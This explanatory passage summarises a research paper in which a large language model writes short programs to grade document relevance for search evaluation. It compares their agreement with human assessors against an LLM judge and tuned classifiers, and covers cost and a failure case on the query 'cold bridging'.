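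*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, November 2026) describes a third approach. Claude Opus 5.5 writes three short programs per topic, which then label every document without using a language model again. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program checks whether a passage names the Salvation Army, whether a sentence about its founding contains the year 1865 or 1878, and whether the passage is mainly about this. A fixed formula turns the answers into a grade, and the label is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down.

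The researchers compared these programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge and with their own tuned version of the topic classifiers. All three received the same 16 labels per topic. These are their levels of agreement with the assessors (alpha):

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.706 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.531 | 0.543 |
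| Web passages, 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.713 | 0.665 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.473 | 0.131 |
| TREC-COVID (research papers) | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.678 | 0.506 |

The programs did best on short web passages, while Sonnet did better on long documents with detailed criteria, which are more like patents and legal files. Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, so they are cheaper than Sonnet for topics with more than about 200 to 350 documents.

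On the three web collections, more than half of the programs' gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. This supports adding labelled examples to a written criterion. But the researchers chose the passages using the assessors' grades, which nobody has before labelling begins. When they instead used the three passages that best matched the query's words, agreement hardly changed.

A program's rules faithfully explain its label because they produced it, but the rules can still be wrong. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program looked for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage explained that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. The assessor gave it 2 out of 3, but the programs gave it 0. A person can read the code to see exactly why, which isn't possible with a language model's rationale. Agichtein and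 colleagues tried four ways of correcting the programs from labelled errors, but none improved agreement on new passages. They didn't test how well people can read and check the code.
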